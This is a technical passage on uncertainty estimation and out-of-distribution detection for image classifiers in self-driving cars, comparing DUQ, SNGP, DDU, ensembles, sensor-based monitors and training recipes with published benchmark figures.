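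The guarantee is loose. With ten blocks and an α of 0.5, L₁ is about 0.001 and L₂ about 58, so two images at distance 1 may have features anywhere from 0.001 to 58 apart. At α = 1 the lower bound is zero, yet developers often set the limit higher. One experiment in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) used a limit of 3, for which the formula gives no useful lower bound. Because the network produces far fewer features than an image has pixels, no choice of α can keep every pair of possible images apart. The condition can hold at best on a smaller set, such as natural photographs.

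*Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) offers a reason the method may work anyway. It proves that, under mild assumptions, residual networks approximately preserve distances in the low-frequency part of an image (the coarse pattern of light and dark), but this guarantee does not cover fine detail. In its experiments on natural images, low-frequency distances were approximately preserved even with limits above 1.

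### DUQ and the distance to class centres

Once the features of unfamiliar inputs lie far away, the output layer has to react to the distance. In deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, replace the softmax layer with one learned centre per class. The layer receives the features h(x), multiplies them by a weight matrix W_c for each class c, and compares the result with the centre e_c:

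K_c = exp(−‖W_c h(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²))

Here n is the number of entries in the vector e_c, and the constant σ sets how quickly K_c falls with distance. K_c is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far from it. The network predicts the class with the highest K_c and outputs that value as its certainty.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference from softmax. Suppose the centre for cars is at (2, 0), the centre for cyclists at (−2, 0), σ is 1, and each matrix W_c is the identity. An ordinary softmax layer for the same features might use the first coordinate as the logit for "car" and its negative as the logit for "cyclist".

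| Features | Softmax confidence | Highest K_c |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), an ordinary car | 0.998 | 0.78 |
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| (8, 6), far from both | 0.9999999 | 0.00000002 |

The softmax layer is most confident about the distant point, because it lies furthest from the boundary between the classes. DUQ would reject that point at any sensible threshold. Dividing the two values of K_c by their sum, so that they look like probabilities, would give exactly the softmax confidence in all three rows. This would hide how low both values are for the distant point, which is the only reason it stands out.

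The middle row shows a weakness of DUQ, which gives a low value both to a mildly unfamiliar object and to a blurred figure that might be a car or a cyclist. Van Amersfoort and his co-authors reply that the network can learn to place the centres of overlapping classes close together, but they concede that DUQ has no formal way to distinguish ambiguity from unfamiliarity.

During training, each K_c serves as the probability that the image belongs to class c, and each centre follows a running average of the features of its class. Instead of spectral normalisation, DUQ adds a penalty to the loss:

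λ · (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the pixels. The penalty discourages both too little sensitivity and too much. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why it works "speculative", because the penalty acts along only one direction at each input and the network could still be insensitive to changes in all the others.

At run time, DUQ takes about 25% longer than a softmax network and roughly a quarter as long as an ensemble of five networks. Training takes 103 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 21 for softmax.

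### SNGP and the Gaussian-process layer

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced, combines spectral normalisation with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process. For each image it works as follows:

1. The regularised hidden layers compute the features h(x).
2. A layer with fixed random weights W and offsets b turns them into D = 1,024 numbers, Φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(W h(x) + b).
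3. The logit for class k is Φ(x) · βₖ, where training has set the weights βₖ.
4. The variance of that logit is Φ(x)ᵀ Σₖ Φ(x). The matrix Σₖ records which directions of Φ the training examples covered, and the program computes it once, at the end of training.
5. The program draws ten sets of logits with these means and variances, applies softmax to each, and averages the class probabilities.

The random layer works because the product Φ(x) · Φ(x′) is approximately exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²/2), which is 1 for identical features, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.0003 at distance 4. An image whose features lie far from those of every training example therefore has a product near 0 with each of them. In an exact Gaussian process, the image's logits would return to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every class, which makes the class probabilities equal.

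Repeating the last step takes little computation because the image passes through the hidden layers only once. In the original CIFAR-10 test, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for a plain network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten.

### DDU and the density of the features

Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the special output layers were necessary. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. It also changes two details that make a standard network insensitive to some differences between inputs. Where the shortcut around a block shrinks the image, DDU averages all four pixels in each two-by-two square, while the usual design keeps only one. DDU also lets a small fraction of each negative value through the ReLUs.

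After training, one more pass through the training images gives the average features μ_c, the covariance matrix Σ_c and the share π_c of each class. When a new image arrives, the program computes its features h and their density,

q(h) = Σ_c π_c · N(h; μ_c, Σ_c)

where N is the bell-shaped Gaussian density. This is close to the Mahalanobis score, but each class has its own covariance matrix. A low density marks the image as unfamiliar. If the density is high, the program looks at the entropy of the softmax output, which is large when the probability is spread over several classes. The deer should then have a low density, and the blurred road user a high density with a high entropy.

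At run time, the method requires one pass through the network and the evaluation of one Gaussian per class. With 512 features, each covariance matrix has 262,144 entries. If a class has fewer than 513 training examples, its matrix has no inverse, so rare classes need a correction or a shared matrix.

### The original experiments

The first results for all three methods came from small images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar set. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for a softmax network and 0.861 for an ensemble of five. DUQ scored 0.927 and the softmax network 0.906 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and house numbers were the unfamiliar one. In that second test, DUQ's score fell to 0.861 without the gradient penalty, below the softmax network, and Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect feature collapse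 was the cause. The penalty lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.2% to 93.2%.

Liu, Lin and colleagues tested how well SNGP distinguishes CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, which is difficult because both contain photographs of everyday objects and animals. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.905 for SNGP, 0.835 for a plain network and 0.888 for an ensemble of ten networks. SNGP also slightly raised accuracy on corrupted images, from 72.9% to 74.6%, so it did not show the loss in fog that Li and colleagues found with outlier exposure.

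Mukhoti and colleagues later compared the methods on one larger network trained on CIFAR-10. The figures are AUROC for three unfamiliar collections, the last of which is a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs:

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Feature density, no spectral normalisation | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 |
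| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DUQ did worse than plain softmax on all three datasets. SNGP lost its lead on house numbers, perhaps because Mukhoti's group scored it by entropy, while its inventors had used a score that depends on the overall level of the logits.

The fourth row matters most for a designer. Measuring feature density in an unconstrained network already gave 1.6 to 2.2 points more than softmax entropy. Spectral normalisation added 1.8 points on house numbers but only 0.4 and 0.5 on the two harder collections. It made almost no difference in VGG-16, an older network without residual connections, which fits the theory. So most of the improvement on the harder collections came from a post-hoc detector that any developer could attach to a finished network. Residual connections may account for some of this improvement, but standard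 networks have had them for years.

The group also tested networks trained on ImageNet against ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of new classes. Its makers chose photographs that a classifier had confidently mislabelled, so the images are close to unknown unknowns. Softmax entropy scored between 0.504 and 0.507, no better than guessing. DDU scored 0.594 and 0.632 on two residual networks, and an ensemble of three scored lower than DDU on both. DDU's scores are better than guessing but far too low for a car to rely on.

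### Rain, dusk and wrong labels

In all these tests, the task was to tell whether an image came from another collection. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Postels, Segu and colleagues tested whether the uncertainty shows that a prediction is wrong. They made familiar scenes gradually harder to see and computed the AUROC for telling wrong predictions from correct ones.

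Besides corrupted CIFAR images, the experiments used two sets of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel. One was Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs, with added effects such as fog and blur. The other was a set of drives rendered in the CARLA driving simulator. Its training images showed midday, and its test images ranged from afternoon to dusk, with the sun as low as five degrees below the horizon, and included four levels of rain.

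| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted Cityscapes | Simulated drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU's feature density | 0.673 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

On the simulated drives, DDU's density did worse than chance, rating wrongly labelled pixels as slightly more familiar than correct ones. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beat softmax entropy, but in their own figures it scored slightly lower on the simulated drives. DUQ also failed to train on CIFAR-100. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports the same problem on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and solves it by replacing the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation and tuning the settings carefully.

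Postels and colleagues also varied how strongly they regularised each network. If preserving distance caused good uncertainty estimates, a stronger constraint should have improved them, at least up to a point. With rotated digits as test images, a stronger penalty in DUQ was associated with worse uncertainty estimates. Stronger regularisation was clearly associated with better estimates only in a different kind of method, which trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features.

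In DDU's defence, the density was never meant to find every error. DDU uses it to reject unfamiliar images and uses the softmax entropy to judge the rest, but the test scored the density alone. Rain at dusk also differs from a deer in that many labels are still right in the rain, while every label for the deer is wrong. But a car meets both on the same road, and a density threshold that treats both as unfamiliar would stop the car in weather it could handle. The critique is therefore a strong argument against using feature density as the only alarm, but a much weaker one against using it with a second signal. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, similarly treats distance to the training data and distance to the decision boundary as equally important. SNGP's output combines the two, which may be why it held up better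 than DDU.

The methods are still used as baselines. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, includes both DDU and DUQ. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, recommends such methods when decisions must be made quickly, but repeats the warning of Postels and colleagues that the methods' reliability depends on architecture and training. It adds that a single network of this kind can't represent several explanations of the same data. If colour and shape separate the training images of cats and dogs equally well, the network learns to use one of them, and its output doesn't show that the other was possible.

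In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without an extra loss that pulls features towards their class centre. The extra loss improved classification but lowered the average AUROC of a Mahalanobis-based detector from 0.948 to 0.937. The difference is slight, and the detector had trained on some of the house-number images from one of the three test collections. Still, the result suggests that DUQ's loss, which also draws each class towards a centre, may help classification while making unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

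### Distance in pixels and difference in meaning

The two-sided condition depends on what d(x, x′) measures. Spectral normalisation controls Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. Postels and colleagues suspect that stronger regularisation failed to help because this distance means little for images.

In pixel space, a slightly brighter photograph of an empty road can be further from the original than a photograph of the same road with a deer in the distance. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. A slightly longer exposure that adds 0.1 to each value moves the image by 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39. A deer that covers 30 by 30 pixels and changes each of those 2,700 values by 0.5 moves it by 0.5 × √2,700, or about 26.

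With the constants from the ten-block example, the condition guarantees that the deer shifts the features by at least 0.025, but it allows the change in exposure to shift them by more than 2,000. A threshold loose enough to accept the brighter photograph could therefore accept the deer as well. The low-frequency result makes this worse, because residual networks preserve the coarse pattern, which contains the entire change in exposure, but may discard the fine detail that mostly makes up the antlers.

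The upper and lower bounds apply the same two constants to meaningful and meaningless changes in pixels, so they don't by themselves make a network respond more to a deer than to a cloud passing over the sun. If a trained network does, it learned this from its training data, and the bounds only allowed it. Liu, Lin and colleagues nevertheless expect the two bounds together to usually give distances that reflect meaning, because the upper bound stops the network from overreacting to meaningless changes and the lower bound stops it from ignoring meaningful ones.

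Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem. Each input has two numbers, both usually between −3 and 3, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. A new input has the values 1 and 1,000. If the second number is a medical measurement, a doctor would want an alarm, but if it is the temperature on a distant planet, the model should ignore it. The training data are the same in both cases, so the developers have to decide which changes matter and build that into the network. They already do this by choosing convolutional layers, which respond to an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the image.

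A tighter guarantee would not solve this problem. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes a network whose designers set both Lipschitz constants directly, and uses it in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty. Such a network could hold L₁ and L₂ much closer together than ten ordinary residual blocks do. But it would then reproduce pixel distances more faithfully, including the one that puts the brighter road further away than the deer. For a safety argument, the developers would need a distance that is large between new and known objects but not between images of the same scene in different light.

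## Ensembles and independent sensors

Developers can train several networks and compare their answers instead of measuring how far an image lies from the training data. If all the cats in the training images are white and none of the dogs are, some networks may learn to tell them apart by colour and others by shape, and these networks will disagree about a white dog. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar images, but their answers on unfamiliar ones depend partly on the random weights each network started with. Disagreement can therefore reveal a lack of knowledge that a single network's confidence score may not show.

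### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For two classes, it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 0.693, when each has half.

Let p₁ to p_M be the class probabilities from M networks, and p̄ their average. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

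H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The first part is the average entropy of the individual members' predictions, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the predicted class and the choice of member. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes it as how much we would expect our uncertainty about the prediction to drop if we knew which parameters had produced it. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

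Take an ensemble that sorts road users into cars and cyclists:

| Members' probability of "car" | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Four of five 0.99, one 0.01 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.453 |
| All 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the top row, every member is uncertain, as might happen with a blurred figure. In the next row, each member is confident, but half of them must be wrong. Both rows have the same average prediction, and only the mutual information distinguishes them. When one of five members disagrees, the average confidence in "car" is still 0.79, so a component with a threshold of 0.7 would report a car even though the mutual information clearly indicates disagreement.

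In the last row, the object may be a car, or it may be a deer that every ensemble member mistakes for a car. The outputs are identical in both cases, so no formula applied to them can reveal the error. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), which uses mutual information to choose the scans a person should review, therefore treats it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty and not as a complete separation of epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

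### Deep ensembles, dropout and shared networks

The standard method is the deep ensemble, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* credits to a 2017 paper by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell. Developers train the same architecture several times, each time from different random weights, and average the predictions.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times the training, storage and computation of one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that running the members in parallel saves time but not computation or storage. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) say that confidence monitors that use a network's internals are impractical on hardware with little memory and computing power. Companies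 also can't train extra members for a learned component they bought without its training data or weights, which they say is common.

Adding members to an ensemble brings diminishing returns. For one ensemble method in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), going from five members to ten raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers as unfamiliar from 0.943 to 0.953. The gain on each of four other unfamiliar datasets was less than 0.01.

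Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Developers normally disable it after training, but with this method they leave it on and run the same image through the network perhaps ten times, with different units off each time. This requires less training and storage than an ensemble, but the repeated passes still take time.

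A third option is to let the members share most of a network. In MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output), one network learns to label several different images at once, with a separate output for each. At run time, every input slot receives a copy of the same image, and the program averages the outputs from a single pass. Other designs attach several output layers, or heads, to one shared body.

Heads on a shared body tend to make the same predictions. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) adds a training objective that rewards disagreement among heads on inputs other than the ordinary training images. It tests this on satellite photographs with spiking networks, which pass signals as brief pulses. With three bodies and five heads on each, the objective raised the AUROC of mutual information by 2.1 to 2.7 points on one architecture and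 by 0.4 to 1.3 on another. On the first architecture, it also beat a deep ensemble of five on all four unfamiliar datasets.

Sharing a body limits an ensemble because feature collapse in the body affects every head, however differently the heads process the features.

### What the comparisons found

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard", based on benchmarks such as the one Ovadia and colleagues published in 2019. It reports that ensembles outperformed approximate Bayesian methods in accuracy, OOD detection and calibration (how closely confidence matches the share of correct answers), but that their lead narrows once developers calibrate the individual members.

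Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, built a harder test called UIMNET. They sorted the 1,000 ImageNet classes by visual similarity and took 266 from each side of the main division. The familiar half consists mostly of man-made objects and the unfamiliar half of animals, so the test resembles the deer problem. Because all the images come from one collection, a detector can't succeed by noticing a different style of photograph. These are the results for ResNet-50 networks, with a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images:

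| Method | Score | AUROC | Unfamiliar images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Entropy | 0.869 | 38.2% |
| Five networks | Total entropy | 0.874 | 37.5% |
| One MIMO network | Entropy | 0.871 | 40.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Total entropy | 0.859 | 35.7% |
| Five networks | Mutual information | 0.792 | 14.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Mutual information | 0.523 | 9.4% |

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz recommend ensembles or MIMO, and write that ensembling improves every measure of detection for every method except MIMO, but their table doesn't quite support this. An ensemble of five ordinary networks detected slightly fewer of the unfamiliar images than a single network did, although the difference is within the variation between runs. The ensemble more clearly helped on familiar images, where accuracy rose from 76.2% to 78.2%. Ensembling improved detection far more in the CIFAR-10 tests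 by Mukhoti and colleagues.

Mutual information measures disagreement between members, which was supposed to be the reason for having several, so its poor result is more damaging. Used alone, it caught 14.4% of the animals, well under half of what one network's entropy caught. This is probably because an unfamiliar animal often makes every member's prediction uncertain in a similar way, which raises the average member entropy that mutual information subtracts. Disagreement under Monte Carlo dropout was hardly better than guessing.

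Measures of ensemble disagreement, such as mutual information, sometimes work better than confidence. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) trained five networks on hospital records from intensive care and tested whether they could recognise the records of newborns as unfamiliar. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.752, against 0.701 for softmax confidence, though in a single run and on data very unlike images. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) used one ResNet to classify corrupted images and an ensemble only to measure how widely predictions spread. With strict thresholds, rejecting images by this spread kept accuracy steadier across types and strengths of corruption than rejecting them by confidence. Both methods used the same classifier, so the ensemble's better accuracy can't explain the difference. A developer who can run an ensemble should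 record both the total entropy and the mutual information, and test each on the kinds of error that matter for the vehicle.

### Larger members and more data

Disagreement also shrinks as the members become more capable. Kirsch considers an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. If the probability of "car" for a given image varies between individual networks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the averages of independent groups of 16 networks have a standard deviation of only 0.05, and this approaches zero as the groups grow. Kirsch trained 24 ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in various ways. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on images of house numbers fell sharply, and its AUROC for detecting these images slowly declined.

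He hypothesizes that a single wide network already acts somewhat like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. In theory, under certain conditions on the starting weights and the learning rate, infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function. The members of such an ensemble would never disagree, even about an unfamiliar object such as a deer.

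Experiments with small networks for handwritten digits partly fit this. Wider networks disagreed less while their accuracy stayed the same. But their AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing rose slightly, so the lower disagreement did not make the ranking worse. Kirsch concedes that other explanations are possible, and reports that splitting a large model into different sub-models recovers some of the lost disagreement. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also suggests that the absolute level of disagreement matters less than the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar images. Its ensemble needs fewer resources than a deep ensemble and disagreed less overall, but its disagreement on unfamiliar images was 3.4 times that on familiar ones, compared with 3.2 for the deep ensemble. Developers who move to a larger network have to choose a new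 alarm threshold, since the larger members may never disagree enough to reach the old one.

More training data can have a similar effect, and Li and colleagues use this to argue against using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. As the number of familiar images grows without limit, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty falls to zero, even for unfamiliar inputs such as deer. Epistemic uncertainty therefore measures whether more familiar data would change the label, not whether an input is unfamiliar.

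They tested the argument on features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They trained a final linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to represent the layer's plausible weights as a Gaussian distribution. With more training images, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, until detection performance approached that of a single fixed set of weights.

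The test's warning is valid but narrow, because only the last layer was uncertain and all the plausible versions shared the same features. Enough familiar data will determine a linear layer's output for every input, but a deep network is flexible enough that many different functions can fit all the familiar images and still differ on a deer. So the argument from unlimited data doesn't prove that a deep ensemble must become useless. Whether its members learn those different functions depends on how they were made, and ordinary ensembles are made by varying little more than the starting weights.

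### Common causes

Safety engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several parts meant to back each other up. Suppose a network confidently mislabels 10% of the unfamiliar objects it meets. If five such networks failed independently, all five would be wrong about the same object in 0.001% of cases. But if half of the errors come from a cause all five share, the joint failure rate is at least 5%, which is 5,000 times higher.

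The members of a deep ensemble share the same images, labels, loss and architecture, and differ mainly in their starting weights. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a collection of images of black dogs and light-coloured cats. If colour is the easiest pattern to learn from it, most or all of the members will learn colour, because different starting weights don't supply the missing photographs of white dogs. In experiments by Li and colleagues, training a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and training four more copies would not change that. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* describes how members that converge to similar solutions give a narrow range of uncertainty around a shared error.

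The ensemble can still catch errors that depend on chance in training. It is least useful for errors caused by the training data, and gaps in that data are the usual source of unknown unknowns. Mud on the camera is another common cause, and it affects every network that reads the image.

Training members on different data removes one cause of shared errors. A network trained in a region with many deer might disagree with one trained in a city centre. This helps only if at least one member's data include the object missing from the others. The developers could then also have added those images to a single training set. Giving a second network a different task goes further. A network that estimates distance has no list of classes to force a deer into, and "something solid, 10 metres ahead" is correct whatever the object is.

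### FuzzOD and the parking car

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes a monitor of this kind for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a parking bay after the driver gets out. The monitor, FuzzOD, computes how consistent the object detector's boxes are with depth and motion cues from an existing vision network. It converts the result into a risk level using fuzzy logic, which applies rules to combine statements that can be partly true, such as "the overlap is low".

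In simulation, the detector usually failed to recognise animals placed in the car park, because it had never trained on any. FuzzOD raised the risk level, and a separate safety component stopped the car. The developers could then collect images of animals and retrain the detector. Esen and Liao give no detection rate and no count of false alarms, so the simulation shows only that the mechanism can work. Stopping in time is also easier in a car park, because the system's top speed there is 2.8 metres per second. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops within about 0.6 metres once the brakes act.

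A later monitor from overlapping authors has published measurements. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FuzzRisk*, run it as follows:

1. A network estimates the distance of every pixel from a single camera image.
2. The program takes the inverse of each distance, so that nearby edges stand out. A one-metre step in depth then produces an edge about 16 times as strong at 5 metres as at 20.
3. It subtracts the average inverse depth map of the training scenes, which removes the road surface in front of the car, and draws boxes around the outlines that remain.
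4. It pairs each of these boxes with the nearest detection and computes their overlap and their relative difference in depth, (d_P − d_S)/d_S, capped at 1. Here d_P is the detector's distance and d_S the distance from the depth map.
5. A box with no matching detection gets the worst values, an overlap of 0 and a depth difference of 1.
6. Fuzzy rules convert the averages over the image into a collision risk.

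If the detector places a pedestrian at 12 metres and the depth map at 10, the difference score is 0.2. A deer at 10 metres that the detector misses scores 1. But if the detector draws a correct box around the deer and labels it "cyclist", the two sources match and the monitor raises no alarm. This may be acceptable for avoiding a collision, because the car will at least treat the deer as an obstacle.

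On recorded street scenes, Liao and colleagues compared these measures with the same measures computed from the true objects within 20 metres. The correlations were 0.65 for overlap and 0.72 for depth, using loose matching rules. They also counted how many of the true objects each source found:

| Condition | Depth-based boxes | Object detector |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 37% | 48% |
| Added image noise | 24% | 21% |
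| Added snow | 28% | 23% |

These figures are low even in normal conditions, partly because a box counts only if it is roughly the right size and at the right distance. The depth-based boxes held up better in noise and snow, which suggests some independence. But both sources got worse together, as expected, because they use the same camera image. Even if their misses were otherwise independent, both would miss 60% of the objects in the noisy images, compared with 33% in normal ones, and the system would raise no alarm for those objects.

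A check that uses a different physical sensor doesn't depend on the camera, so a bad image can't make both the detector and the check fail. Lidar measures distance directly, so the check can be a geometric rule that needs no training. The rule raises an alarm if enough laser returns come from above the road surface in the car's planned path and the detector reports nothing there. It works in the dark and doesn't need a class for deer. It will raise false alarms for exhaust steam or a drifting plastic bag, and the two sensors can still fail together in heavy smoke, which scatters laser pulses and blocks the camera's view. Radar penetrates smoke better but gives a much coarser picture.

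Developers can also lose this independence in software. If they feed camera and lidar data into one network trained on a single set of labelled classes, the network may learn to ignore lidar returns that match none of those classes. For the lidar to help catch the network's confident errors, developers need a path from the raw returns to the alarm that bypasses the network.

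## How ordinary training choices help or harm detection

Developers choose most of a training recipe for accuracy on familiar images. They distort or blend the training images, soften the labels, or start from a network pretrained on a larger dataset. Unlike training on outliers, these choices aren't meant to help detect novel inputs, but they shape the features and logits that most detectors use. If these choices also improved detection, a team could pick the most accurate network.

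### Accuracy as a guide

In 2022 Vaze and colleagues reported that classifiers that are more accurate on known classes also tend to be better at recognising when an image belongs to an unknown one. This is plausible because a network that can tell more kinds of object apart needs more detailed features, which are less likely to be the same for a deer and a cyclist.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested the idea on 525 publicly available classifiers. They took unfamiliar classes from ImageNet-21k, a collection about twenty times larger than the usual one, after removing classes that overlap with the 1,000 familiar ones. Each network then got its own test:

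1. For every unfamiliar class, the program computes the network's average softmax confidence on 150 images.
2. It sorts the classes by this average, so that the ones the network is most confident about come last.
3. It picks eleven groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest.
4. For each group, it measures the AUROC for separating 50 other images per class from familiar test images.

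A fixed set of hard images would be unfair to the network used to choose them. Difficulty also varies greatly between networks, and most unfamiliar classes appeared at every difficulty level for at least one of the 525 networks.

Accuracy and average AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 means the two orderings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Within that group, average AUROC correlated more strongly, at 0.54 to 0.77, with how well a network's softmax confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. At the hardest level, detection was close to guessing. Every network labelled more than half of the photographs of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a familiar class that looks almost the same.

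The same group's companion paper, *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), tested 523 public classifiers on familiar images only. It measured coverage, the share of images a network can label at a given accuracy if it may decline the rest. One vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to one another) reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, that means labelling 23,500, with about 235 errors, and declining 26,500. At 80% coverage, its accuracy was 95%.

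EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, so more than one in twenty of even its most confident answers were wrong. A smaller vision transformer with lower overall accuracy reached 95% at every coverage below 50%. A developer who relies on overall accuracy can therefore misjudge how often a model is confidently wrong, even when every input is familiar. We also can't infer anything about the deer from the 99% figure, because every image in the test belonged to a class the network knew.

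### Fifty-six recipes for one network

The classifiers in these two studies differ in architecture, size and training data, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of any one choice. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, held all three constant. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each. None of the networks had been tuned to detect novelty. The eight sets of unfamiliar images ranged from objects similar to the familiar ones, through textures, plants and animals, to handwritten digits, clothing and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

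Among networks no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate networks, the correlation was −0.082, and across all the networks it was 0.04.

The rise comes mostly from adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to make it err. Fifteen of the 56 networks belong to this family, and the strongest alterations lowered both accuracy and detection. So the first correlation is weak evidence that accuracy itself helps. The second is so small that the accuracy of a good network hardly predicts anything. Individual recipes show far larger differences. These figures are averages over all detectors and all eight sets:

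| Training recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 0.889 | 42.3% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 0.895 | 40.2% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 | 40.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 | 58.9% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 | 62.9% |
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 0.706 | 73.2% |

The first row is a network from the adversarial family trained with alterations of size zero, which is ordinary training. AutoAugment and AugMix distort each training picture, for instance by rotating it or changing its colours, but keep its label. MixUp and CutMix combine two pictures and their labels. TorchVision 2, a training recipe from a popular software library, uses MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger distortions and an average of the weights over training.

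AugMix and MixUp gave nearly the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 0.056. The most accurate network, trained with TorchVision 2, was among the worst for detection. A network can be accurate and still detect well, though. Two other modern recipes both reached about 80% accuracy, but one had an AUROC of 0.867 and the other 0.757, a difference that a team comparing accuracy alone would miss.

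Adversarial training looks less harmful in the larger survey, where Galil and colleagues found that it made no difference to detection. The two results are compatible, because networks trained on very slightly altered images also did about as well as ordinary ones in the ResNet-50 study.

### MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing

MixUp trains on a weighted average of two pictures, xᵢ and xⱼ, and of their labels:

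x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in proportions λ and 1 − λ, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one picture into the other and weights the labels by area. If a blend is 70% car and 30% cyclist, the loss is lowest when the network gives the two classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which means a gap of only ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between their logits. With an unblended photograph of a car, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap widens, however large it gets.

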